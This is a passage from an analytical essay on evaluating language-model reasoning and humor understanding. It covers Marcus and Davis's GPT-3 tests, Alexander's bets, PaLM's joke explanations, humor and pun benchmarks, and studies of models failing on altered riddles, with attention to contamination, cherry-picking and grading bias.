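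A wording that helps with one kind of problem may also do nothing for another. In 2022 people found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. Davis tried the phrase on a question about when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 generated an argument that someone must bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

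### Marcus and Davis run the whole set

The next day, Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreeing that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but seeing "zero qualitative change". He argued that larger collections of text had made the models better at matching patterns without giving them an understanding of the world. Some of the published examples might also have entered the training data. He complained about limited access too, since borrowed accounts had allowed roughly 150 tests of GPT-3 and only 14 of DALL-E 2, enough for "a pretty good hunch".

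GPT-3 was by then open to the public, so Davis and Marcus (2022) reran the whole set, not just the failures, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. Removing duplicates and using one setting left 80 tests. The new version succeeded on 40, failed 32 and gave flawed answers to eight. Its success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size.

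The rerun found a question that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020 but got wrong in 2022. If six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven frogs, but in 2022 GPT-3 answered five. Alexander's method could not detect this kind of regression because he tested only old failures.

The two sides also disagreed on the six prompts both had tried. Alexander counted four right answers, one half-right and one wrong. Davis and Marcus counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. For the lawyer in the bathing suit, they got almost the same text as Alexander but marked it wrong, partly because their version added that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather. Their marking was generally strict. In a prompt where a restaurant forgot to bring a soup spoon, the new model sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, or using a fork or a straw if there were no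 spoons. They marked the answer a failure because it suggested a fork.

Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the new model gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its mistakes were subtler. These totals don't show that improvement because they count both the cremation company and the fork as failures.

Davis (2022) described another set of published results, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned leaving out about ten correct answers to variations on one story.

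### The bet that Alexander declined

Marcus offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4. He predicted that if it was basically GPT-3 with more data, and OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that there was no point in betting, because they could obviously find many problems.

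Alexander and Marcus could both be right, because a new model can correct every failure on an old list and still fail on other simple prompts. If a model fails a share *q* of the simple prompts that a critic invents, the critic needs on average 1/*q* attempts to find a failure. That means two attempts if the model fails half the prompts, 20 if it fails 5% and 100 if it fails 1%. At a 5% failure rate, a critic who tried 300 prompts in a day would expect to find 15 failures, enough for a new list.

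Marcus's lists leave out how many prompts a model passed before it failed one, and Alexander's list leaves out how many prompts the earlier model passed that the new one would fail. Neither gives an estimate of *q*, which would require a fixed sample of prompts chosen without regard to the models' answers.

Their underlying disagreement was about what causes the failures. Marcus thought that a system with a model of the world would never make such ridiculous mistakes, so a system that makes them must lack one, however much text it was trained on. Alexander doubted that people have a separate ability to model the world, and suggested that we may build our understanding from simpler pattern matching and that larger networks might do the same. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 and reasoned better, and Alexander saw no reason for the improvement to stop below human level. If GPT-2 could solve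 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, a later model might solve all of them.

Alexander then put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% compared with GPT-3's 63%. The child's score is a *human baseline*, meaning the score of people who answer the same questions under the same conditions. One child is a very small sample, but the result weakens the claim that only a mind without a model of the world would fail such questions, since hardly anyone would say a five-year-old lacks such a model.

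The scaling argument also had a gap, because a rise from 20% to 40% doesn't guarantee a later rise to 100%. Alexander gave this theory of the mind a close to even chance of being right. Alexander's main objection was the more modest one that a small model's mistakes don't show that a much larger model will make them, and I think that objection is hard to answer.

### GPT-4 and the moving goalposts

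In 2023 a LessWrong author put the same fifteen prompts to GPT-4 and reported that it answered all of them correctly. This time no individual prompts were reworded, but the author gave GPT-4 one general instruction at the start, to complete each prompt briefly.

By then the prompts had been public for about three years, and a commenter thought they were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. Another doubted that this would help much, because the web pages mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers. But the magazine article also explained the right ones, such as tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs.

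Both reruns included a check for contamination. Alexander tried one similar example alongside each prompt and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand, but his post doesn't include the similar examples. The LessWrong author tried rewording "a couple of examples", and GPT-4 did just as well. These checks make it less likely that the models had only memorised exact sentences, but they are too small to rule out soft contamination. Later researchers have tested altered variants more systematically.

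The LessWrong author challenged Marcus to write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb, most of which would still do the same to GPT-5. This would have been a better bet than the one Alexander declined. If more data and larger models can't fix the cause of the failures, a critic should be able to find some that last, but if the failures are just the current model's weak spots, most of them should disappear.

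Alexander had described the dispute as a cycle in which critics say that a task requires true intelligence, a larger model does the task, and the critics pick a slightly harder one. People often call this "moving the goalposts". Marcus answered that the goalposts had not moved, because he and Davis had already set them out in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. A LessWrong commenter argued that nobody has an exact definition of flexible, human-like intelligence, so critics can reasonably say that a model isn't there yet as long as people keep finding important abilities it lacks.

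This defence works for the claim that a particular model falls short of human intelligence, but not for the claim that a particular task is beyond this kind of model, which a single valid success refutes. Critics who make the second claim and then switch to the first have changed the standard the model has to meet, even if the first claim is true.

The tasks became harder over time. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests ranging from simple sentences that Google Translate got wrong in 2016 to high school and introductory undergraduate mathematics problems in July 2025. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus used the example of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple had found that a version of Claude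 solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight.

The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, a model that solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles would get about 99.8% of its moves right, and at that rate it should still solve about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles. Small random slips therefore can't explain the collapse at eight discs, but the result alone doesn't show the cause.

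Marcus's broad conclusion from 2020 has held up badly, because language models from the same family of technology as GPT-2 have since produced new mathematical proofs. In a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus described his main claim, made in 2022, more narrowly, saying that more training data alone would not solve models' problems with reasoning and made-up facts. The success of current models doesn't settle that claim, because developers have changed much more than the amount of data.

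### A bet about five pictures

Vitor, one of the commenters who disagreed with Alexander in June 2022, thought DALL-E 2 made mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world. DALL-E 2 could draw the things a user asked for but often combined them wrongly. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might end up wearing the lipstick.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* quotes the written terms of a $100 bet between Alexander and Vitor. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the image generator Alexander chose as the best then available and have it produce ten images for each. Besides the astronaut, the prompts described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral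 holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Allowing ten images per prompt is generous, because a model that draws a scene correctly one time in five has about an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries.

Alexander declared victory that September in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, after Google's Imagen produced what looked like three correct scenes. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one as a farmer because it was "wearing a little hat". Another Google model, Parti, got two scenes right and a third in its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten.

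Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge asked its professional raters to judge Imagen's pictures. They accepted only the picture of the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In January 2024 Chen's team gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five.

The marking remained a problem. In late 2024 the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, although the model produced only four images per prompt. Alexander gave it three, apparently based on the same images.

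The outcome was much clearer on 1 June 2025, when ChatGPT's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The written terms kept both sides from choosing easier or harder prompts later, and they set a standard that Alexander's early claim could fail to meet. They didn't specify how red a basketball had to be, so the bet needed a judge. They also didn't settle whether GPT-4o had the kind of understanding Vitor had in mind. The five prompts had been public for three years, and Alexander found that GPT-4o still made mistakes on a harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key.

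Marcus complained in the comments that Alexander had gone after "a rando" and that GPT-4o had only "kinda sorta" solved Marcus's own, slightly harder image challenges. Another commenter tried some of them on ChatGPT. It correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many mistakes when asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20.

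The commenter suspected that ChatGPT understood the request but had trouble drawing it, since image generators tend to set every watch to 10:10. To test this, the commenter asked for code to draw the watch as a diagram. ChatGPT no longer set the hands to 10:10 but still got the time wrong. Claude got it almost perfect, but it is a different model, so its success is weak evidence of what ChatGPT had understood.

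## The unpublished jokes in Google's PaLM paper and later tests of joke understanding

Whereas Gary Marcus had published questions that models failed, in April 2022 Google published jokes that its new language model, PaLM, had explained. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Narang and Chowdhery announced in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022) that it could give high-quality explanations of "novel jokes not found on the web". They described this as a task that requires several steps of logic, knowledge of the world and a deep understanding of language.

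Journalists went further. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) called the result another step towards human-level intelligence, and said that AGI, a machine with abilities as general as a person's, might arrive sooner than expected if PaLM also learned to write jokes. Slashdot reposted a CNET report under the title *Google's AI Is Smart Enough To Understand Your Humor*, which described the AI as understanding jokes rather than explaining them.

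### What Google asked PaLM

Each prompt contained two well-known jokes with explanations, to show PaLM what kind of answer to give, followed by a new joke. Google's researchers wrote the two examples before testing any jokes and did not change them after seeing PaLM's replies. They also turned off the randomness in PaLM's choice of tokens, so they couldn't generate many explanations of a joke and publish the best one.

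The PaLM paper showed six jokes, all written by its authors, who could still have chosen which ones to print. One reader of the method description couldn't tell whether these were all the jokes the authors had tried or only the ones that PaLM explained well.

In the joke that Google used for its announcement, the company hires an eloquent whale for its TPU computer chip team, and the whale teaches the team to communicate between two different pods. PaLM's explanation correctly defined a pod as either a group of whales or a group of TPUs, but it ended with a muddled account in which the whale could really communicate between groups of whales and the speaker was only pretending that it could do so between groups of TPUs.

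The joke may well have been new, but it relied on two existing meanings of "pod". The Next Web quoted the paper's admission that its jokes shared "abstract premises", such as wordplay and reversed expectations, with existing jokes. So soft contamination was still possible, for example if PaLM's training data included a similar pun with an explanation.

The prompt also labeled the text as a joke, so PaLM didn't have to detect whether there was anything to explain. Later researchers found that such labeling makes a big difference.

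### The same prompts on GPT-3

Soon after the announcement, a forum user tried the same prompts on GPT-3. The user wrote the introduction to the post before running anything, and promised to publish the first reply to each prompt however bad it was. The user kept the default settings, except for allowing replies of up to 1,000 tokens and setting an option called "Best of" to 10. With that option, the software generates ten replies and returns the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This selection is automatic, but it means that GPT-3 and PaLM did not answer under the same conditions.

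GPT-3 returned nothing for the sixth joke. The user then added "Explanation:" to the prompt, got an answer, and reported the change.

One reader thought GPT-3 explained the jokes better than expected but not as well as PaLM. It did much worse on a second set of prompts from the paper, which asked for conclusions from a short text. In one example, a woman unbuckles her seatbelt and looks down at clouds, so she must be on a plane. The reader pointed out that the comparison favoured PaLM, because nobody had selected GPT-3's answers and Google might have selected PaLM's. The reader also noticed that both models, when asked about the inventor of the programming language Python, wrote that he "would not need to look up variable scope on StackOverflow". The reader searched for a common source and found the phrase only in copies of the paper.

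The readers could not agree on what one of the jokes meant. It was about reviewing an intern's "CL" on the intern's last day. GPT-3 took "CL" to mean a cover letter, and one reader at first didn't realize this was wrong. Another explained that it is Google jargon for "change list", a set of changes to a program that a colleague has to check. Even with that explanation, the readers had several interpretations. The intern might have written far too much code, written a normal amount of terrible code, or saved up months of work and submitted it all at once. Or the reviewer might have been lazy, or the intern might no longer have cared about mistakes. One reader remarked that if people had this much trouble, the joke didn't look promising as a test for AI.

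The joke's writers presumably knew what they meant, but they didn't publish an answer key. GPT-3's mistake mostly shows that its vocabulary lacked a piece of Google office slang. Google also built PaLM, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the model's training data had included the term.

### Recognising, explaining, preferring and writing

"Understanding a joke" can mean recognising that a text is a joke, explaining why it is funny, picking the funnier of two jokes, or writing one. *A good pun is its own reword* (2024) tested recognition, explanation and writing as separate tasks. Google's six jokes tested only explanation.

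The first large test to separate some of these abilities used The New Yorker's caption contest, in which readers send in captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) used 14 years of contests for three tasks. A model had to pick the right caption for a cartoon from five, tell a highly rated caption from an ordinary one, and explain the joke. One cartoon showed people with enormous coffee mugs, and its winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" To explain it, a model has to notice the size of the mugs and work out that so much coffee would need a lot of milk.

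GPT-4, working from written descriptions of the cartoons, chose the right caption 84.5% of the time, while three people who saw the pictures scored 94%. When the task was to predict which caption the magazine's editors had preferred, GPT-4 scored 68.2% and the people 64.6%. A much smaller model that was given the two captions but no information about the cartoon scored 64.5%, so a model can match untrained people at picking the editors' favourites without being given what the joke is about. People were better than GPT-4 at predicting the public's votes, scoring 83.7% to its 73.3%.

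For the third task, crowdworkers compared GPT-4's explanations with those written by a member of the research team, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human explanation in 67.7% of 130 cases. GPT-4 often misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one of them says he isn't a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation wrongly identified the hole as the modern architecture.

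This result dates from May 2023, when models were already improving quickly. In the same study, crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's 93% of the time.

### Why explanations are hard to mark

Two good explanations of a joke may have hardly a sentence in common, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one answer. Researchers sometimes score a model's text by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. Hessel and colleagues found that GPT-3 did slightly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although people overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4.

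Asking people which explanation they prefer has its own problems. The crowdworkers mostly agreed with each other when they compared GPT-4's explanations with GPT-3's, but much less when they compared GPT-4's with a person's. They may also have rewarded style. In eight cases all three raters preferred GPT-4's explanation to the human one, and in five of those both made the same point. GPT-4's wording was sometimes more formal, detailed or fluent.

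A marking scheme can make judges look at an explanation's content. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for both accuracy and completeness. A complete explanation loses accuracy marks if it adds something false, and one that says only "this is a pun on *dyed*" loses completeness marks. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

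They applied this to 600 jokes, 150 each of four types:

- puns on two meanings of one word
- puns on two words that sound alike
- jokes from the website Reddit that need only common knowledge
- Reddit jokes about particular people or events

Eight models each explained every joke, producing 4,800 explanations. One of the researchers marked them all in about 40 hours, or roughly 30 seconds each. Two students marked 320 of them again, and the markers agreed on whether an explanation was good about 80% of the time. A gain of a few percentage points might therefore only reflect more lenient marking.

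Performance still differed clearly by type of joke. Models did best on jokes that used words with two meanings and worst on jokes about people and events. GPT-4o did best overall, but no model was reliable on every type. In one joke, the detergent brand Tide could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because it had found a new market in teenage snacks, a reference to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The large models of each family identified the reference, but GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, gave the explanation that teenagers are messy eaters and so need more detergent.

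That explanation sounds sensible, and a marker who had never heard of the craze might accept it. Loakman and colleagues acknowledged that the models had probably seen most of the 600 jokes in training, though the researchers rarely found explanations of the jokes online. For the jokes about events, a wrong answer could simply mean that the model didn't know about the event.

### A list of points and a model as judge

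Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, used a stricter way to grade explanations of jokes. Their test, HumorBench, uses about 300 cartoons with captions. For each one, the researchers listed one to three facts that any correct explanation must contain, 499 in all. In one cartoon, a shark with a person standing on its back asks another shark, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" An explanation has to say that the sharks see the person as groceries. The models read a description of each cartoon and wrote an explanation of the caption, and GPT-4o checked whether it contained each required fact. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 87.5%.

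Narad and colleagues compared GPT-4o's decisions with 300 decisions by human experts, and the two agreed 92% of the time. GPT-4o passed 14.8% of the answers that the experts failed and failed 6.5% of those that the experts passed. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o was a lenient judge and that HumorBench scores are an upper bound.

This conclusion doesn't hold for strong models, which give few bad answers for a lenient judge to pass. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit a sample of 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, in which GPT-4o failed five of the good ones and passed two of the bad. Its score would be 77%, when the experts would have given it 80%. In general, if a model's true score is *t*, the judge reports

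reported score = *t* × (1 − 0.065) + (1 − *t*) × 0.148

A model with a true score of 40% would get about 46%. To get 87.5%, o3 would need a true score of about 92%, assuming the judge made the same kinds of mistakes with o3 as with the three models in the sample. Such a judge scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

The judge was also instructed not to penalise extra details. A model that gave three different readings of a caption could therefore pass if one was right, although a person who did this would seem to be guessing.

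Some of the required facts are debatable too. In one cartoon, a man sits on a giant egg while a woman tells her friend, "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." To pass, an explanation had to say that it should be obvious to the man that the egg isn't his, because humans don't lay eggs. Only 27% of models passed. Some of the models that failed may have missed the joke, but others may have left this point out because it is so obvious.

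Narad and colleagues collected the 100 items that models missed most often, including the egg, into a harder version of the test. Even o3 scored only 60% on this version. Building a test from questions that models have already got wrong, called *adversarial filtering*, is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score doesn't show how often a model would misunderstand an ordinary cartoon.

### Puns with the joke taken out

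All these tests asked models to explain real jokes. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025), in *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, also gave them fake ones. The answer to the title is "dogma", and in all 350 puns in their test, Phunny, the answer similarly begins with a word from the question but is otherwise unrelated to that word. The researchers wrote the puns themselves, searched the web for each one and discarded 20 that seemed to be already online.

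They made the fakes by replacing the first word. "What do you call a cart that draws maps? Cartographer" is a pun of this kind, and changing "cart" to "van" removes the wordplay. The models had to say whether they understood the joke and why. The table compares four of the nine models with a group of 60 people.

| | Real puns accepted and correctly explained | Fake puns rejected |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 4.7% |
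| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6% | 40.3% |
| Phi-3.5, a small model | 14.9% | 47.7% |
| People | 87.9% | 90.9% |

The model that did best on real puns was one of the worst at rejecting fake ones. For example, it classified a line about a van that draws maps as a pun on the double meaning of "cartographer". Phi-3.5 rejected the most fakes, but that is hardly evidence of insight because it also did badly on real puns. Ranking the models on either set alone would therefore be very misleading.

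In this part of the test, the models saw no examples of the pattern, so they had to work out what made a real pun. When Cocchieri and colleagues asked models to supply a missing punchline, they did give five examples, and o3-mini got 93.9% right, compared with 85.7% for people. But this task is more like solving a crossword clue than understanding a joke. A solver who looks for a word that starts with "dog" and means something incontrovertibly true can find "dogma" without noticing that it is funny.

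When the models wrote such puns on subjects of their choice, all of o3-mini's were valid, but only 38% of its subjects were different from one another, compared with 82% for people. Readers couldn't see this repetition from a post that showed only one of its puns.

### The Cardiff and Venice study

Researchers from Cardiff and Venice similarly took 200 puns, most of them already known, and changed the key word in four ways (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025, *Pun Unintended*). For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" is a pun on "drag on", and replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong" or the random word "tick" ruins it. These are *altered variants*, known puzzles or jokes changed so that the remembered answer is wrong. Researchers have also made them from logic riddles.

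The seven models often still classified the altered sentences as puns. GPT-4o, the best of them, correctly rejected 59% of the sentences with a word like "prolong" but only 33% of those in which the replacements sounded like the original words. The researchers suspected that the models were internally repairing the puns and then judging the repaired versions. They also found that models tended to classify any sentence of the form "Old bankers never die, they just..." as a pun, regardless of its ending.

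The 33% figure is less damning than it looks. The sound-alike version of the fairy-tale pun ends in "brag gone", which sounds so much like "drag on" that a person might call it a terrible pun rather than no pun. The researchers acknowledged that experts had not fully checked the new sentences and that some could be accidental puns. The "wyvern" version is a better test because it keeps the meaning of "dragon" but loses the sound the joke depends on.

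Cardiff University's announcement, *Why the long interface?* (2025), was much less careful. In it, one of the researchers called the models' understanding of puns "just an illusion", and another said that their success rate could drop to 20% on unfamiliar puns, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If a test contains only ruined puns, a model that always answers "pun" will score zero, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a model understands less than one that guesses at random. The low scores show a strong tendency to answer "pun", although the same models correctly rejected most random sentences.

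Google's announcement cited good explanations of a few real jokes as evidence of deep language understanding, while Cardiff's cited bad judgements about ruined jokes as evidence of no understanding at all. Both conclusions are too broad, because a model can explain real jokes well and still misjudge ruined ones, as o3-mini did in Phunny.

### From "it explained the joke" to "it understands"

The likelihood ratio shows how much a model's "yes, I get it" is worth. Suppose that someone doesn't know whether a text contains a pun and asks o3-mini. In Phunny it accepted roughly 95% of the fakes. Even if it accepted every real pun, the ratio would be only

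P(accepts | real pun) / P(accepts | fake pun) ≈ 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

and its answer would be almost no evidence that there was a joke to get. People accepted at least 87.9% of the real puns and at most 9.1% of the fakes, which gives a ratio of nearly 10.

A model's explanation of a joke can tell us more than its claim to understand it. When asked about the pun that a car that fixes things is a "carpenter", GPT-4o said that it got the joke, but gave the made-up reason that "penter" suggests someone who repairs things. PaLM's explanation of the whale joke named the right word, "pod", and both of its meanings. It is hard to see how a model could do that without some knowledge of how the joke works, even if it had seen the pun before.

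Google could have made its claim stronger by also testing the model on a few broken jokes. For example, the whale joke loses its pun if the whale teaches the team to communicate between two different "offices" instead of "pods". A model that still explained a pun would be relying on the instruction to explain a joke, or on the fact that whales live in pods. Piper's chess test needed the same kind of control.

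Some evidence also suggests that explaining jokes draws on more general abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero to reason by having it solve problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Narad and colleagues found that R1-Zero explained cartoons clearly better than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, and nearly as well as R1, which was also trained on other material. R1-Zero can't have learned about cartoons from the extra mathematics, so it had presumably become better at using what it already knew. They also found that, with OpenAI's o-series models excluded, models ranked in almost the same order on HumorBench as on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The reported correlation of 0.943 is consistent with a comparison of just six models, so it is much weaker evidence than the R1-Zero result.

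Loakman and colleagues saw no such benefit from reasoning. They used two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and the smaller of the two did worst of all eight models tested. They suspected that it often started with a reasonable explanation and then abandoned it as it reasoned further. Training on mathematics may help only large models with jokes.

None of these tests measures whether a model finds anything funny. A person can explain a joke without being amused, or laugh without being able to say why. "It understands the joke" might therefore mean that a model can explain the joke or that it finds the joke funny, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

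### Which results still hold in 2026

Some of the older findings are out of date. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reported that ChatGPT could explain puns that fitted a pattern it had learned, but not other kinds. Two years later, o3-mini was better than people at completing a type of pun designed to be unfamiliar. The result that people preferred human explanations to GPT-4's in two thirds of cases describes a model from early 2023, so it shouldn't be quoted as a fact about AI today.

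Models have also caught up with ordinary people at picking the funnier caption. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained an openly available model on discussions and guides by caption writers, then on worked examples of how to interpret a cartoon. It picked the caption that the public preferred 76.1% of the time, more often than non-experts or o3 did. The researchers kept the test cartoons out of the first stage of training.

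During training, a smaller model scored the reasoning on its attention to the picture and its style. Vural and colleagues were pleased that when either score was high, the chosen caption was right more than 70% of the time. But in up to 30% of these cases, the model gave a well-rated explanation for the wrong choice.

The tendency to see jokes that aren't there has lasted longer, but it varies too much between models to support a general claim that AI can't tell a pun from a non-pun. *I See What You Did There* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on puns that combine a picture with words. With a prompt that hinted at a pun, Claude recognised 97.4% of the real puns based on sound but correctly rejected only 13.4% of the fakes. A prompt that hinted that there was no pun doubled the rejection rate to 26.8%. Keeping the original hint but also asking for an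 explanation raised it to 35.3%, while two other models rejected 91.0% and 78.6% of the fakes under the same conditions.

Writing jokes is a separate question from explaining them. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry in a contest where models write jokes and people judge them. According to the paper's subtitle, the system "barely clears the bar". We can't predict next year's contest results from progress in explaining jokes.

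A recent paper doesn't necessarily test recent models. Su, Huang and colleagues wrote in *PunGraph* (September 2026) that language models still struggle with puns. The large models they compared were GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used the much newer GPT-5.5 to prepare the test but didn't include it among the models tested. GPT-5.5 sorted thousands of puns by whether they play on two meanings of a word or on similar sounds. Two other models checked its work, and people stepped in only when the models disagreed.

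## Well-known riddles with the details changed

A riddle with a changed detail normally still has an answer, but a different and often much easier one, so researchers can check whether a model's answer reflects the change. Changing a pun's key word, by contrast, usually leaves no joke to explain.

In a well-known probability puzzle, an ant sits on each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the question is how likely it is that any two meet head-on. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely combinations of directions. The ants avoid each other only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

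In a well-known riddle, an ant sits at each corner of a triangle, and each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The probability that any of them collide is 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the riddle so that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". No two ants can then meet head-on, so the answer is 0, but GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4.

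One reply treated each ant's choice as a coin flip between clockwise and anticlockwise, which is the right first step for the original puzzle. The arithmetic that followed was correct, but for the wrong puzzle. In another reply, the model quoted the new wording and said it was interpreting it as "randomly pick a direction", so it had registered the change and treated it as a mistake. This is understandable, because picking at random normally requires more than one option, and a person might also suspect a typo. "All the ants walk clockwise" would have been a fairer test.

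Another of their riddles produced a mistake that is harder to excuse. In the original, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they must be dead. In the altered version, the lions haven't eaten for three days. All three models still gave the remembered answer, and one supported it with the false claim that lions "cannot survive that long without food".

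### Twenty-five riddles and 149 altered versions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 25 riddles and logic problems, mostly from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and collections of brainteasers. They wrote 149 altered versions by hand, changing numbers, rules or other details so that the answer changed too. In one, a man has to measure out four litres using several jugs, but one already contains exactly four litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything.

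The researchers tested 11 models, all from May 2025 or earlier. They give no scores for the original riddles, but describe the leading models' accuracy as near-perfect. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%) and GPT-4o (29.5%).

The other five were smaller models that anyone can download. The researchers also gave these models a stricter prompt, which told them to read the riddle twice, check their answer against it, and not use "memorized solutions" or assume standard interpretations.

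| Model | Altered riddles solved | With the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi-4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% |

A warning against relying on memory helped every model a little. The commercial models improved by about 10%, but Qwen still failed more than 40% of the altered riddles.

Comparing two models on a single altered riddle can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 riddles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, but 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 that Sonnet 4 failed. A test using one of those 62 riddles, picked at random, would have favored the older, weaker model 40% of the time.

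Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also examined how the smaller models went wrong. They split 50 solutions into steps and used GPT-4o to classify each step, although it agreed with human markers only 71% of the time. Roughly half of the steps were sound, and 25% to 35% reached a false conclusion. In fewer than 6%, a false premise led to a true conclusion. The most common problem with a premise was that it was true but too weak to support what followed. The second most common was that it assumed something the riddle didn't state.

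The researchers concluded that the main error was "phantom recall", their term for repeating a memorised solution that no longer fits. But none of their categories shows whether a wrong answer was the answer to the original riddle. A small model can also fail an altered riddle because it can't do the reasoning, and these figures don't separate the two causes.

Some of the answer keys are also questionable. In the key for the lion riddle, the correct choice is the fire, because the altered text puts it in a fireplace. But the text describes a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", which many people would refuse to enter. In another riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The original answer is that the river is frozen, and the new one is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later turned this riddle into a choice between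 those two answers, and they narrowed 42 other open-ended versions in the same way.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much simpler question and changed only the numbers:

*Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have?*

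The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The number of brothers doesn't matter. The researchers made four versions with small numbers and tested each model on each version at least 30 times, using several different instructions about how to answer.

A 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. This happened whether it was told to think carefully or to output only the answer. Its 48% average doesn't show this difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, also with large swings between versions of the puzzle. Most of the other models in this first round stayed below 40%, and some never gave a right answer.

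To find out why, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family but asked easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls is *M* + 1, the same as the answer to the original question. Even models that had scored close to zero on the original question did well on the easier ones. They could add small numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to do so when the question was about her brother.

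Repeating the question in a challenge shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how well the model handles other questions of the same kind. One person could ask GPT-4 the version with one sister 60 times, get a right answer nearly every time and report that it had mastered the puzzle. Another could ask the version with four sisters and report the opposite just as confidently.

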